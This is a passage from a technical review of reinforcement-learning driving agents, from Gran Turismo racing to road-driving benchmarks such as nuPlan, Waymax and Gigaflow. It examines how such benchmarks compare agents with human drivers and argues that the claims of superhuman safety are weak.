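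GT Sophy's strategy was still weak. It passed at the first opportunity on a straight, which sometimes left the opponent enough room to pass it back, and it fought opponents who were about to slow down for a penalty anyway. This may be partly because its discount factor of 0.9896, at ten decisions a second, makes it look only about ten seconds ahead.

### Letting language models write the reward

GT Sophy's designers tuned its reward by hand over a long period. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, tested whether AI models could do most of this work. Their only description of the task was to "win races while obeying standard motorsport rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Each round had five stages:

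1. A language model, GPT-4o, writes ten reward functions as computer code, including the weights.
2. A filter keeps five of them.
3. Reinforcement learning trains an agent with each.
4. GPT-4.1, a model that can interpret video, compares the agents in pairs, using footage and driving data, and a ranking of the results selects the best.
5. A person watches the winning agent and writes comments, which go into the next request for code.

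After four rounds of the search, an agent trains with the final reward for the full length of time. Each round trains five agents for a fifth of that time, so the four rounds take about as much training as four GT Sophys, at roughly ten days each.

The filter is meant to avoid training agents on bad rewards. It checks each new reward function against the video model's earlier choices between pairs of agents. If the function gives the higher average reward to the preferred agent in P out of n pairs, its alignment score is

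(2P − n)/n

A function that agrees with 24 of 30 choices scores 0.6, and one that agrees with half scores zero, no better than chance. Ma and colleagues found that the score needed about 100 choices before it predicted which agents the model would prefer. Each run collected ten choices per round and had only 30 by the last round, so the filter probably helped little.

The video model was a better substitute for human judges. It agreed with people who knew the game 74% of the time, while those people agreed with one another 79% of the time. When given only video, it agreed with them 63% of the time.

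Ma and colleagues tested the final agents in four-lap races, starting each agent in last place against 19 built-in drivers. An agent counted as finishing last if it spent more time off the track or touching other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. They repeated the whole procedure ten times for each method.

| Method | Runs within both limits | Runs with a better average finishing position than GT Sophy | Best agent's average distance from the leading car |
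|---|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Ten rewards per round, no human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |
| GT Sophy | – | – | 318 m |
| Human expert | – | – | 549 m |

Most agents were acceptable when one person gave comments four times per run. Without those comments, most were unacceptable, and they tended to break the limits on contact and leaving the track, faults that GT Sophy's human designers had also struggled with. People had also given the game's variables clear names and explanations beforehand.

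Seven of the method's ten runs failed to beat the hand-written reward even with human help, so Sony AI goes too far when it concludes in its retrospective that reward design can now be automated where words can specify the goal. Newer models might need less help, but the method still works by trial and error, which Knox and colleagues list as a warning sign, and its judges can penalise only the faults they notice.

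The weights seem harder to choose than the terms. All 200 generated reward functions that Ma and colleagues examined covered progress, collisions and track limits. Adjusting only the weights could make nearly all of them agree almost perfectly with their best one on recorded driving. However, an agent retrained with adjusted weights finished higher but collided more.

### Racing from camera images

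GT Sophy received the exact position and speed of every nearby car from the game. The agent in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) instead received a forward view shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, along with speed, acceleration and steering data. During training, the critic also received the exact shape of the track ahead, but the finished agent drives without this information because the critic is needed only for training.

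The agent, driving alone on the track, beat the fastest of more than 130,000 players in each of three settings. It was faster than that player in 94% of its laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and all of them at Spa. When the critic also had to work from images, lap times were worse and one training run failed. The agent was sensitive to lighting, so its performance dropped considerably at a different time of day.

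Lee and colleagues extended the method to races. They gave the policy a memory because other cars often block the view, and without it the agent couldn't overtake anyone. They compared the agent with Mikail Hizal, a world champion in 2019 and 2020, in separate races. Each started last against 19 of the game's built-in drivers and was scored on the lead over the best of them after four laps.

The agent beat all of Hizal's results in Tokyo and at Spa, and most of his results at Sarthe, where it spent more time touching other cars than he did. The test mainly measures how quickly a driver gets past slower traffic, and doesn't show how the agent would cope with a champion defending a position. Hizal also had only three attempts per track, restarting after any spin, while each version of the agent had 500 races.

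### A simulated test driver

Racing teams use simulators to compare car setups, but they still need a good driver to try each one. An agent trained on only one car can make a better setup look slower. Fuchs and colleagues gave their agent's car more tyre grip without retraining the agent, and it lost a tenth of a second instead of going faster.

In *Towards an Autonomous Test Driver*, Subosits, Lee and colleagues (2024) at Toyota's research institute trained one policy on four versions of a Lexus racing car. The policy's inputs include the car's set-up, so it can adjust its driving to suit. The reward covers progress, track limits, tyre wear and abrupt use of the controls.

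| Set-up | Professional's best lap (seconds) | Agent's best lap (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.38 | 96.63 |
| Less grip at the front | 99.06 | 97.46 |
| Less grip at the rear | 99.13 | 96.90 |
| More grip all round | 96.82 | 95.76 |

The agent was faster than the professional in every version of the car. Both did best with more grip and second best with the standard car, but the order of the other two versions differed. Losing grip at the rear makes a car unstable, and this slowed the agent by only 0.27 seconds because it could correct a slide quickly, while the professional lost 0.75 seconds. A team that relied on the agent's results might choose a car that its human driver couldn't control as well as the agent could.

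Subosits and colleagues therefore also trained agents to drive more like the professional. Copying the professional's actions made the agent choose similar controls in the same situations, but its path round the track stayed just as different from the professional's. A penalty for leaving the professional's path reduced this difference by over 99%, and the average lap became about a quarter of a second faster. The professional's path was apparently slightly better than the one the agent had found alone.

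### What a lap time leaves out

GT Sophy reacts in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with 200 to 250 for professional athletes, but this doesn't explain its speed on an empty track. When Wurman and colleagues retrained it with delays of up to 250 milliseconds, it still beat the best human lap at Maggiore. The retraining matters, because Fuchs and colleagues' agent, trained without a delay, lost over six seconds a lap when tested with a delay of 150 milliseconds. Neither test included other cars, and fast reactions probably help most when another driver does something unexpected.

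GT Sophy also received data on the load on each tyre and could track the cars behind it as precisely as those ahead. Human drivers had some advantages too, since they could see the kerbs, change gear and adjust the traction control. The camera-based agents removed much of the difference in sensing, though they still received exact speed and acceleration from the game.

These agents were specialized, and most trained for days on one car and one track. Fuchs and colleagues' agent got stuck in a hairpin when they moved it to an unfamiliar circuit. The version of GT Sophy that Sony later released in Gran Turismo 7 can drive over 500 cars, but GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo 7’s Sophy AI Project Turns Five Years Old* reports that it still has difficulty with extreme tuning and engine swaps. Racing circuits also lack the pedestrians, traffic lights and oncoming cars found on public roads.

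Crashes also matter less in racing. In the October race at Sarthe, the GT Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track, dropped to last place and still won. Crashes matter even less in a time trial, because only the best lap counts. An expert who studied Fuchs and colleagues' agent said that copying its line would mean hitting the wall 999 times out of 1,000. Lee and colleagues' reward subtracts as much for a light touch as it gives for six metres of progress. By the earlier rough estimate for American roads, a crash is equivalent to 43,000 kilometres of travel.

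## Judging the match with human drivers on road-driving tests

In a racing game, a human champion and an agent can drive the same track. In road-driving tests, researchers usually compare the agent with a recording of a person driving, or with crash statistics for millions of people. The recording can't respond to anything new, and the statistics cover roads, drivers and weather that the simulator leaves out.

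| Test | Length of a drive | Score | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 15 seconds | 0 to 100 for progress, safety margins, speed and comfort, with zero for serious failures | The recorded driver, replayed |
| NAVSIM | 4 seconds | 0 to 100 on similar criteria | The recorded driver |
| Waymax | 8 seconds | Separate rates for collisions, off-road events and other faults | The recorded driver, replayed |
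| CARLA | 1 to 3 km | Percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction | None |
| Gigaflow's long test | 10 minutes | Kilometres between incidents | Crash statistics |

The tests reward different kinds of driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalizes running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not penalize running red lights and strongly rewards progress. A car that ran red lights without hitting anyone could therefore score well on nuPlan. Agents in CARLA are usually compared with a rule-based planner. Gigaflow scored 92 on the Longest6 routes and the best such planner scored 83, but that comparison includes no human drivers.

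### A recording that can't react

The table gives scores on Val14, nuPlan's standard set of 1,118 scenes, first in replayed traffic and then in reactive traffic (IDM cars). PDM-Closed is the rule-based planner, and DriveRL is the agent trained by reinforcement learning in *DriveZero*, a September 2026 report from the carmaker Xiaomi.

| Driver | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic | Scores from |
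|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 93.5 | 80.3 | Jaeger and colleagues |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 92.1 | Jaeger and colleagues |
| CaRL | 91.3 | 90.6 | Jaeger and colleagues |
| Gigaflow | – | 93.8 | Cusumano-Towner and colleagues |
| DriveRL | 95.2 | 94.3 | *DriveZero* |
| DriveRL with search | 95.5 | 94.5 | *DriveZero* |

The recorded human driver's score falls by 13.2 points when the traffic becomes reactive. Collisions account for the whole drop, since the collision score also falls by 13.2 points, from 98.8 to 85.6, while the progress score stays at 99.0.

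Suppose a driver pulled out just after a lorry had passed. In the simulation, the lorry follows the middle of its lane at a speed set by a formula, so it may arrive two seconds later than it really did. The real driver would have waited, but the replayed car pulls out anyway and hits the lorry's side. A collision score of 85.6 implies a crash in about one scene in seven. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so if people really drove like that, they would crash about every 700 metres.

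The reactive column therefore can't show that any agent drives better than a person. The replayed column is fairer, because the other traffic moves as it did when the human's drive was recorded. There, CaRL scores 2.2 points below the human and PDM-Closed 0.7 below. A better comparison would put people in a driving simulator and give them the same scenes as the agents, as Subosits and colleagues did with a professional racing driver.

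Even the scores in the replayed column understate how well the human drivers drove. The collision score of 98.8 implies collisions in about 13 of the 1,118 scenes, but those scenes cover less than 112 km in total, and the recorded drivers almost certainly hit nobody. The replay itself may be causing collisions, because a controller steers the simulated car along the recorded path and may not follow it exactly.

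### DriveRL's lead over the recordings

DriveRL also beats the recorded human in replayed traffic, by 1.6 points on Val14 and by 4 points (90.0 to 86.0) on a set of 272 harder scenes. In reactive traffic, its lead on the harder scenes grows to 20 points (89.2 to 68.8), but most of that lead is probably because the recorded driving cannot react to other vehicles.

Before acting, the version with search simulates the policy's preferred action and up to 63 alternatives for five steps each. It adds the reward from those steps to the critic's estimate of the reward that would follow, and switches to an alternative only if its total beats the preferred action's by a set margin. Search raised the average score across six nuPlan settings from 93.0 to 93.6.

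DriveRL's lead in replayed traffic shows that it satisfies nuPlan's scoring rules better than the recorded drivers, who were not trying to satisfy them. DriveRL, by contrast, trained on nuPlan scenes with a reward for safety, comfort and compliance that resembles the score. Half of its training scenes used IDM traffic, the same kind used in the reactive test.

Xiaomi's team also tried using self-play to control some of the other cars. This helped little on nuPlan. They attribute this to the benchmark's IDM traffic, which doesn't reward natural interaction. They still use self-play for the version intended for real roads, so they don't treat the nuPlan score as the final measure of a good driver.

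*DriveZero* lists scores of 93.9 and 93.1 for CaRL, which are higher than those in the table. They probably come from the second version of CaRL, whose additive reward followed nuPlan's scoring and raised its scores by about 2.5 points.

### Losing to a planner on progress

NAVSIM uses nuPlan's recordings but scores only four seconds of driving from each starting moment. *DriveZero* reports a higher total score than the human driver's for two of its agents, DriveRL and a camera-only planner called DriveZero-Scale, which learned by copying DriveRL.

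| Driver | No collision | Stays on the road | Time to collision | Comfort | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| PDM-Closed | 94.6 | 99.8 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 99.9 | 89.1 |
| DriveRL | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 91.5 | 95.8 |
| DriveZero-Scale | 99.2 | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 92.5 | 95.3 |

The human does at least as well as both agents on every criterion except progress, which accounts for nearly all of the 5.2 points missing from the human's score. DriveZero-Scale's collision score of 99.2 implies a collision in roughly one scene in 125, or one every 5 km if each four-second scene is driven at 10 m/s. A driver who crashed that often would not be better than one who never crashed, however much progress either made.

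The human's low progress score also depends on how the test measures progress. On nuPlan the human scores 99 for progress and PDM-Closed 92, while on NAVSIM the human scores 87.5 and PDM-Closed 99.9. Both tests use recordings from the same collection, so the reversal comes from how progress is measured, not from a change in how people drive.

The camera-only planner has another advantage over the human driver, who was driving to a destination, not trying to maximise the score. The planner proposes 64 paths, predicts how each would do on the six parts of the score, and drives the one with the highest predicted total.

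### Waymax and the collisions that people didn't have

Waymax counts a collision whenever the outlines of two road users overlap, seen from above. Fu and colleagues report that, in IDM traffic, the replayed human driver collides in 0.61% of clips and leaves the road in 0.32%. With Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report 0.43% for collisions and 0.43% for leaving the road.

The 0.61% collision rate for human drivers can't be a real crash rate. It amounts to 269 collisions in Gigaflow's test, which used 44,097 clips of under 100 metres each, less than 4,410 km in all. Over that distance, people would be expected to have 0.005 crashes at the national rate of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, or 0.18 at the San Francisco rate of one per 24,800 km, which includes minor contacts. Nearly all of the 269 collisions must come from faults in the recorded positions and outlines or from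 side effects of the replay.

Another test by Cusumano-Towner and colleagues supports this. They counted overlaps in recordings from the same collection, with no simulated agents. The car that made the recordings overlapped with something in 0.5% of cases, other vehicles in 0.8%, cyclists in 5.5% and pedestrians in 30%. Most of the pedestrian overlaps cannot be real collisions, because far fewer than 30% of pedestrians are hit in any nine seconds of traffic. People who walk close together or push a pram could easily produce overlapping boxes.

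They then simulated the same scenes with Gigaflow. Gigaflow's car collided in 0.06% of the cases where the recorded car had no overlap and in 32% of the cases where it had one. A policy that never moves any car also "collided" in 28% of the cases with a recorded overlap, so many of these overlaps must exist from the start of the simulation.

Gigaflow's lower collision rate in Waymax is therefore weak evidence of safer driving. The rate may be lower partly because a policy can move away from a false overlap that appears mid-clip, whereas a replayed car has to repeat it. The software also differed slightly, because the human figures come from the original Waymax paper and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues corrected a fault in the IDM cars before testing Gigaflow.

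The replayed human does far better in Waymax's reactive traffic than in nuPlan's. One likely reason is that Waymax's IDM cars keep to the paths real drivers took and change only their speed, while nuPlan's follow the middle of the lane. Waymax's clips are also shorter, which leaves less time for traffic to drift away from the recording.

### Is 99.16 better than 99.07?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues combine the Waymax results into a single score:

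score = progress × share of clips with no collision and no off-road event

Progress is the total distance driven divided by the distance the recorded drivers covered, capped at 1. Gigaflow drove 7% farther than the recorded drivers, so its progress counts as 1 and its score is 99.16. The paper gives the human score as 100 − 0.61 − 0.32 = 99.07.

This subtraction assumes that no clip contained both a collision and an off-road event. If some did, it counts them twice, and the human's true score is higher. The figure of 99.07 is therefore a minimum, although Sisask and colleagues print it as "≤ 99.07". The maximum is 99.39, reached if every clip with an off-road event also had a collision.

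Gigaflow's 99.16 lies between the two. The human would match it if about 40 of the 44,097 clips contained both events. That is more than a quarter of the human's off-road clips, so Gigaflow probably has the higher score, by less than a tenth of a point. With so many false collisions in the data, a difference this small has no practical meaning.

The score is more useful for comparing agents that are far apart. Sisask and colleagues' better network scored 96.35, and Fu and colleagues' best cloned policy scored about 94.3.

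### Sorting collisions by cause

If most recorded collisions are false, someone has to check each one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues checked every collision Gigaflow had in Waymax and nuPlan.

| Cause | Waymax (44,097 clips) | nuPlan (1,118 scenes) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty starting position or sensor noise | 78 | 9 |
| Behaviour of another road user | 104 | 6 |
| Avoidable mistake by Gigaflow | 5 | 0 |
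| Total | 187 | 15 |

In Waymax, the faulty starts usually involved a pedestrian who already overlapped with the car. The other road users were IDM cars that, for example, swerved into Gigaflow's car. In four of the nuPlan collisions, pedestrians walked into the car while it was standing still or trying to avoid them, because replayed pedestrians don't react. In the other two, another vehicle had broken a traffic-light rule.

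The CARLA analysis covered infractions of all kinds, not only collisions. Of these, 33% were attributed to gridlock caused by CARLA's own traffic, 20% to pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road, and 16% to imprecise checks at stop signs and red lights.

A larger share of weaker agents' failures comes from their own driving errors. In the 56 Waymax failures that Sisask and colleagues examined, the car hit the road edge in 32%, ran into a vehicle that had braked in 14%, passed another vehicle too closely in 13%, and moved into another vehicle's lane and was hit in 11%.

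Anyone who audits the agent's collisions should also audit the human's. Before any audit, Gigaflow had fewer collisions in Waymax than the replayed human, 187 against 269. After the audit, Gigaflow has five, which is more than the expected number for people over that distance, well below one.

Gigaflow had five avoidable collisions in at most 4,710 km of driving, which is one every 940 km or less. San Francisco's ride-hail drivers averaged 24,800 km between contacts of any kind, including those that other people caused. The comparison is harsh on Gigaflow because the clips come from dense city traffic, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list faulty perception data and aggressive IDM cars as contributing factors in the five collisions, though all five were still real mistakes.

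### Who is at fault

Before anyone watches a video, fault rules determine which collisions count. If an agent has stopped at a red light and another car hits it from behind, CARLA counts the collision as the agent's fault, as Jaeger and colleagues note. Waymax also records the collision, because it has no fault rule. The rule that Cornelisse and colleagues use excludes it, because the other vehicle was not in front.

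Cornelisse and colleagues' rule also excuses an agent that causes a rear-end collision by braking for no reason. A rule based only on position and movement can't distinguish this agent from one that had a good reason to stop.

nuPlan deducts points only for collisions that its rule attributes to the agent. Gigaflow scored 98.4 out of 100 on this measure, a loss equivalent to about 18 of the 1,118 scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who watched the videos of its 15 collisions, blamed it for none. The automatic rule therefore seems to have held the agent responsible for most or all of the collisions that people excused.

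The rule for counting collisions also determines which human figure to use. If the test counts only collisions where the agent is at fault, the agent's rate should be compared with the national figure of one crash per 829,000 km. This assumes that exactly one driver is to blame for each crash, so the number of at-fault drivers equals the number of crashes. If the test counts every collision, whoever caused it, the agent's rate should be compared with how often one vehicle is involved in a crash, which is once per 484,000 km for crashes reported to the police and once per 228,000 km for all crashes.

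### Three million kilometres between incidents

Gigaflow's strongest claim to beat human drivers is that its cars average over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. An incident is any collision or off-road event, however minor and regardless of fault. This appears to be about 13 times as far as an American vehicle travels between crashes of any kind, and 120 times as far as the San Francisco drivers travelled.

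Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the test in a modified version of the training simulator. They placed 50 cars in each simulated world, all driven by the same policy with reward weights that favour safe, conservative driving. They removed the random variation in how the cars responded to their controls, restored CARLA's normal traffic lights, and made each car perceive vehicles as 10 cm larger on every side. The cars made 15 decisions a second, compared with 3.3 in training.

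| Condition in the test | Effect on the comparison with people |
|---|---|
| Every other driver is a careful copy of the same policy | Favours the agent |
| The agent knows the exact positions of up to 40 nearby vehicles | Favours the agent |
| The roads come from the maps used in training | Favours the agent |
| All road users are vehicles 2 to 5.5 metres long, so there are no pedestrians or heavy lorries | Favours the agent |
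| There is no bad weather, mechanical failure or random variation in control | Favours the agent |
| The lightest contact counts, whoever caused it | Counts against the agent |
| The driving is urban, while national human figures include motorways | Counts against the agent |

The extra 10 cm and the faster decisions are less of a problem, because a real car could use both. Judging by the distance and time, the average speed was about 20 km/h. This low speed gives a careful driver more time to react but also means many junctions per hour of driving.

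The identity of the other drivers probably matters most. A person's crash rate includes collisions with people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, while every car in this test is trying to avoid a crash in the way that its neighbours expect. Gigaflow's results with other kinds of traffic are far worse:

| Other traffic | Distance per collision, all causes | Distance per avoidable collision |
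|---|---|---|
| Copies of Gigaflow | Over 3 million km, off-road events included | – |
| IDM cars in Waymax | At most 25 km | At most 940 km |
| IDM cars and replayed pedestrians in nuPlan | At most 7.5 km | No avoidable collisions in under 112 km |

The figure in the first row is at least 3,000 times the audited Waymax figure. Some of that gap comes from faulty data and from scenes that start in difficult positions, so the gap doesn't measure only the effect of unfamiliar drivers. Still, it means the 3 million km can't be used as a crash rate for driving among people.

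Cusumano-Towner and colleagues present the result as a demonstration of robust traffic simulation and give the human rates only for reference. The result is impressive evidence of that robustness, because fifty independent cars can share a town for years of simulated driving without colliding. This is useful to anyone who needs background traffic.

### How far an agent has to drive

Suppose that people crash once every L kilometres on average, and that an agent drives D kilometres without crashing. If the agent were only as safe as people, and its crashes were independent of one another, the probability of such a clean record would be

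P(no crash) = e^(−D/L)

To be 95% confident that the agent is at least as safe as people, this probability has to be no more than 5%. That requires

D = L × ln 20 ≈ 3L

With L = 829,000 km, the agent has to drive 2.48 million km without a crash. If it crashes during the test, it has to drive farther:

| Crashes during the test | Multiple of the human interval | Distance at one crash per 829,000 km | Distance at one crash per 24,800 km |
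|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 2.5 million km | 74,000 km |
| 1 | 4.7 | 3.9 million km | 118,000 km |
| 2 | 6.3 | 5.2 million km | 156,000 km |
| 5 | 10.5 | 8.7 million km | 261,000 km |

These are minimum distances, and a good agent can easily fail the test. An agent that crashes half as often as people has only a 22% chance of driving 2.48 million km without a crash, and one that crashes a tenth as often has a 74% chance. The tester should therefore plan a longer drive and decide on its length beforehand, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes an agent more likely to pass by luck.

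By this rule, the benchmark scenes cover far too little driving to compare an agent's crash rate with that of human drivers. An agent that drove all 44,097 Waymax clips without a collision would show only that it crashes less than once every 1,470 km. Completing nuPlan's 1,118 scenes without a collision would show only that it crashes less than once every 37 km. Short clips also miss crashes that take longer to develop than a clip lasts, no matter how many clips are combined.

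Gigaflow covers 7.2 million km an hour during training, so it could cover 2.48 million km in about 20 minutes. Testing against the US rate of fatal crashes, one per 146 million km, would need about 440 million km, or 61 hours. But these tests would apply only to the simulator's traffic, which is made up of copies of the policy, so a crash-free record of any length would give no confidence about the policy's crash rate among people.

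### The competent and careful driver

In January 2026 a United Nations working party approved draft rules for automated driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, a system must not pose an unreasonable risk and must drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than matching the average crash rate, which includes crashes by drunk or distracted drivers.

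"Competent" and "careful" are different requirements. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 10 m/s. A competent driver might take one second to react and then brake at 7 m/s². The car covers 10 metres before the brakes act and needs another 7.1 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 5.5 m/s. A careful driver who had slowed to 7 m/s because of the van would stop in time, after 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 metres.

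Whether the collision was avoidable therefore depends on which driver is the reference. Someone who looks only at the last two seconds of the video would call it unavoidable. An agent that reacts in 0.1 seconds would need only 8.1 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so it could meet the standard in this scene without a careful driver's caution. Whether Gigaflow could have avoided its nuPlan collisions with vehicles that broke a traffic-light rule also depends on the reference driver, since a careful driver sometimes sees such a vehicle coming and slows down.

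The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the regulation at its session of 22–26 June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185, covering passenger and goods vehicles of all sizes and some light vehicles. UN News (2026) describes the requirement as matching or exceeding "a competent human driver", without the word "careful", and names Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among the supporters.

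Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, explains that manufacturers have to show they meet this standard by presenting a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The rules do not set a required number of kilometres or a benchmark score. This avoids giving developers a fixed target to train towards, such as nuPlan's score, but leaves more to the judgement of whoever assesses the argument.

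Simulation can supply only part of the evidence. A parallel UN regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, calls for virtual, track and real-world testing, a company safety management system, and monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use. A manufacturer could include a result like Gigaflow's 3 million km in its evidence, but would have to justify every condition in which the simulated traffic differs from the road.

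## Camera input and real roads

Most of the road-driving agents described so far received privileged input and controlled a simulated car. Before anyone can compare such an agent with a person at the wheel, its policy has to work from camera images, in which a parked lorry can hide a pedestrian and a distant traffic light covers only a few pixels. It also has to control a real vehicle, whose response depends on its load, tyres and the road surface.

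The reward can stay much the same because it is needed only during training, when the simulator still has every object's exact position and can penalise a collision with a car that the cameras did not capture.

### Training in reconstructed streets

In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a policy in photorealistic copies of real streets. They picked 4,305 clips of dense, risky traffic from 2,000 hours of expert driving. They turned each clip into a 3D scene by *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a street as a cloud of soft coloured blobs that a computer can draw from new viewpoints. The policy first learns to copy the experts, then trains with PPO in 3,968 of the scenes, with one step of imitation for every four of reinforcement learning.

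Only four reward terms remain, all of them penalties. The car loses points for hitting a moving road user, hitting a fixed object, straying too far from the expert's path, or pointing too far from the expert's direction. Any of these also ends the episode, partly because the simulated images become noisy after one. The reward has no term for progress, presumably because the car has already learned to move by imitation. A drawback of this design is that it penalizes a safe detour if the expert didn't take it.

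The policy collided in 8.9% (about 30) of the 337 scenes kept for testing. The same network trained only by imitation collided in 22.9%, and the best of three other imitation planners collided in 27.0%.

Gao and colleagues did not achieve this with the reward alone. They also added terms to the training loss that push the network toward the right correction. After a collision with a car ahead, for example, these terms make braking more probable. Without them the collision rate was 24.9%, no better than imitation. This fits the warning from Charraut and colleagues that rewards alone are too weak a signal to train a large vision network.

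RAD still drives much less safely than the people who recorded the clips, who presumably had no collisions. Some of its 30 collisions may have been unavoidable, though, because the other road users replay their recorded movements and don't react to RAD.

### Self-play with rendered views

Photorealistic images take too long to render for large-scale self-play. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a much simpler world, in which cars are plain boxes, lanes are flat strips and traffic lights are small spheres. Its simulator, Gigapixel, extends PufferDrive and runs at about 50,000 agent steps per second on one GPU.

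Rewards train only a privileged teacher, which learns by self-play for 25 billion steps. Rowe and colleagues keep all of Gigaflow's reward terms, but split the lane term in two and add a penalty for speeding, for a total of eleven. The camera policy is the student and learns by imitating the teacher. The student drives the cars in the rendered scenes, and the teacher demonstrates the next four seconds of driving from each position the student reaches. This is the interactive form of imitation that Ross and colleagues proposed, with a trained network in place of the human expert. In a test with a small network, this method reached a given driving score in about 1/3,000 of the steps that reinforcement learning from images needed.

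The student then has to learn to use real photographs. Rowe and colleagues pair each photograph with a Gigapixel drawing of the same moment. They freeze the planning part of the network and retrain the vision part until both images produce similar internal signals. Without this matching, the simpler of their two students scored 19 out of 100 on a photorealistic test, down from 33.

A privileged teacher can pass on decisions that the student's camera images don't justify. For example, the teacher may brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van when the student can see only the van. In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training the camera policy directly with PPO, without a teacher. They train it for 50 billion steps, using the same eleven kinds of reward term. Each car has four cameras, with images of just 96 by 54 pixels.

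They compared it with two privileged policies trained for the same number of steps. One of these didn't receive three quantities that a camera can't measure directly, such as the speeds of other cars. The table shows the share of cars that committed each fault at least once in self-play at normal traffic density.

| Policy | At-fault collision | Off-road event | Red-light violation | Kilometres per infraction |
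|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged input | 4.3% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 33.5 |
| Privileged input, three quantities removed | 3.7% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 27.0 |
| Camera images | 6.0% | 1.8% | 5.8% | 11.6 |

The camera policy stays on the road as well as the others do, but it runs red lights about six times as often. Yin and colleagues suggest that the lights are too small in the images. A heavier penalty probably wouldn't help much if the network can't distinguish red from green in time.

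At blind corners the camera policy drove more sensibly than the privileged policy. It approached slowly whether or not a car was coming, as a careful person would. The privileged policy accelerated when the hidden road was empty, because its input showed that nothing was there. A student copying the privileged policy would learn to speed up at some blind corners and not at others, with nothing in the images to explain the difference.

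All of these results come from drawn images. Yin and colleagues leave the move to real photographs for later work.

### How much is lost by using cameras

HUGSIM, a test built from reconstructed streets, gives a rough idea of the loss. Its score is the share of the route completed multiplied by an average for safety and comfort. The table shows results on the same 345 scenes, scaled to 100. The last two rows come from *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains a camera policy to choose the same actions as a privileged policy that learned by self-play in TerraZero.

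| Policy | Input | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR, trained to copy people | Cameras | 35.7 |
| DrivoR, trained by Rowe and colleagues' method | Cameras | 38.5 |
| *DriveZero*'s camera policy | Cameras | 46.6 |
| TerraTransfer++ student | Cameras | 51.8 |
| TerraTransfer++ teacher | Privileged | 52.7 |

The student scores less than a point below its teacher, but the gap is probably larger on unfamiliar streets, because 300,000 of the student's roughly 2.1 million training images came from HUGSIM's test scenes, although they covered only a tenth of the route length. Both TerraTransfer++ policies also have an advantage over the others in the table because they choose one action at a time, so the test scores a substitute plan that always meets the comfort limits.

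The teacher receives the exact position of everything and still scores only 53, so poor vision can't explain most of the missing points. In some of the hardest scenes, other cars hit the agent whatever it does. Xiong and colleagues tested a larger set of HUGSIM scenes and found that, in the hardest category, a car that accelerates straight ahead outscores every policy that reacts to traffic.

Rowe and colleagues found something similar. In the hardest scenes, the DrivoR trained to copy people outscored theirs, 32.5 to 21.6, because it drove fast enough to escape. Over the whole test, it also hit things at an average of 5.3 m/s, compared with 2.0 m/s for theirs.

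None of these comparisons includes a human driver, but NAVSIM has a human reference. On NAVSIM, a second TerraTransfer++ student, which plans four seconds ahead, scores 95.5 overall, compared with 94.8 for the recorded human driver. The student's higher total doesn't mean it drives more safely, because it scores 92.2 for time to collision and the human scores 100.

### From a simulated car to a real one

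At 10 m/s, a car whose brakes respond 0.2 seconds late travels 2 metres before it begins to slow. A policy trained without that delay will brake too late, then perhaps too hard. In *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025) consider it infeasible to model accurately everything that affects a real car, since even tyre temperature matters.

Researchers often begin with toy-sized vehicles, which are cheap and safe to crash. Li and Okhrin (2023), in *A Platform-Agnostic Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Effective Sim2Real Transfer*, trained a policy on a circular track in one simulator, then tested it in another simulator and on small robot cars. Conventional image processing estimated the car's position and angle in the lane, and the policy used those estimates as input. The reward depended on lane position, speed and heading, with a penalty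 of 1 point for colliding or leaving the road.

The study included people only in the simulator. Twenty-five players drove by keyboard while watching the view from the car's camera. Each had at least 20 minutes of practice and six attempts. In its fast mode, the agent's median score beat the best player's score on all five tracks. On the first track it covered 62 metres in a minute, compared with the best player's 56, and spent less time outside the drivable area. In its slow mode, it scored below the best player on every track. A keyboard is also a poor substitute for a steering wheel, so these results are weak evidence of superhuman driving.

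Li and Okhrin compared the agent with a simple automatic controller and with other trained agents on the real robots. The agent drove up to 65% faster than the controller and needed help once in tests of three robots. *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a policy trained entirely in simulation also drove a small robot of this kind on two physical tracks, with and without obstacles.

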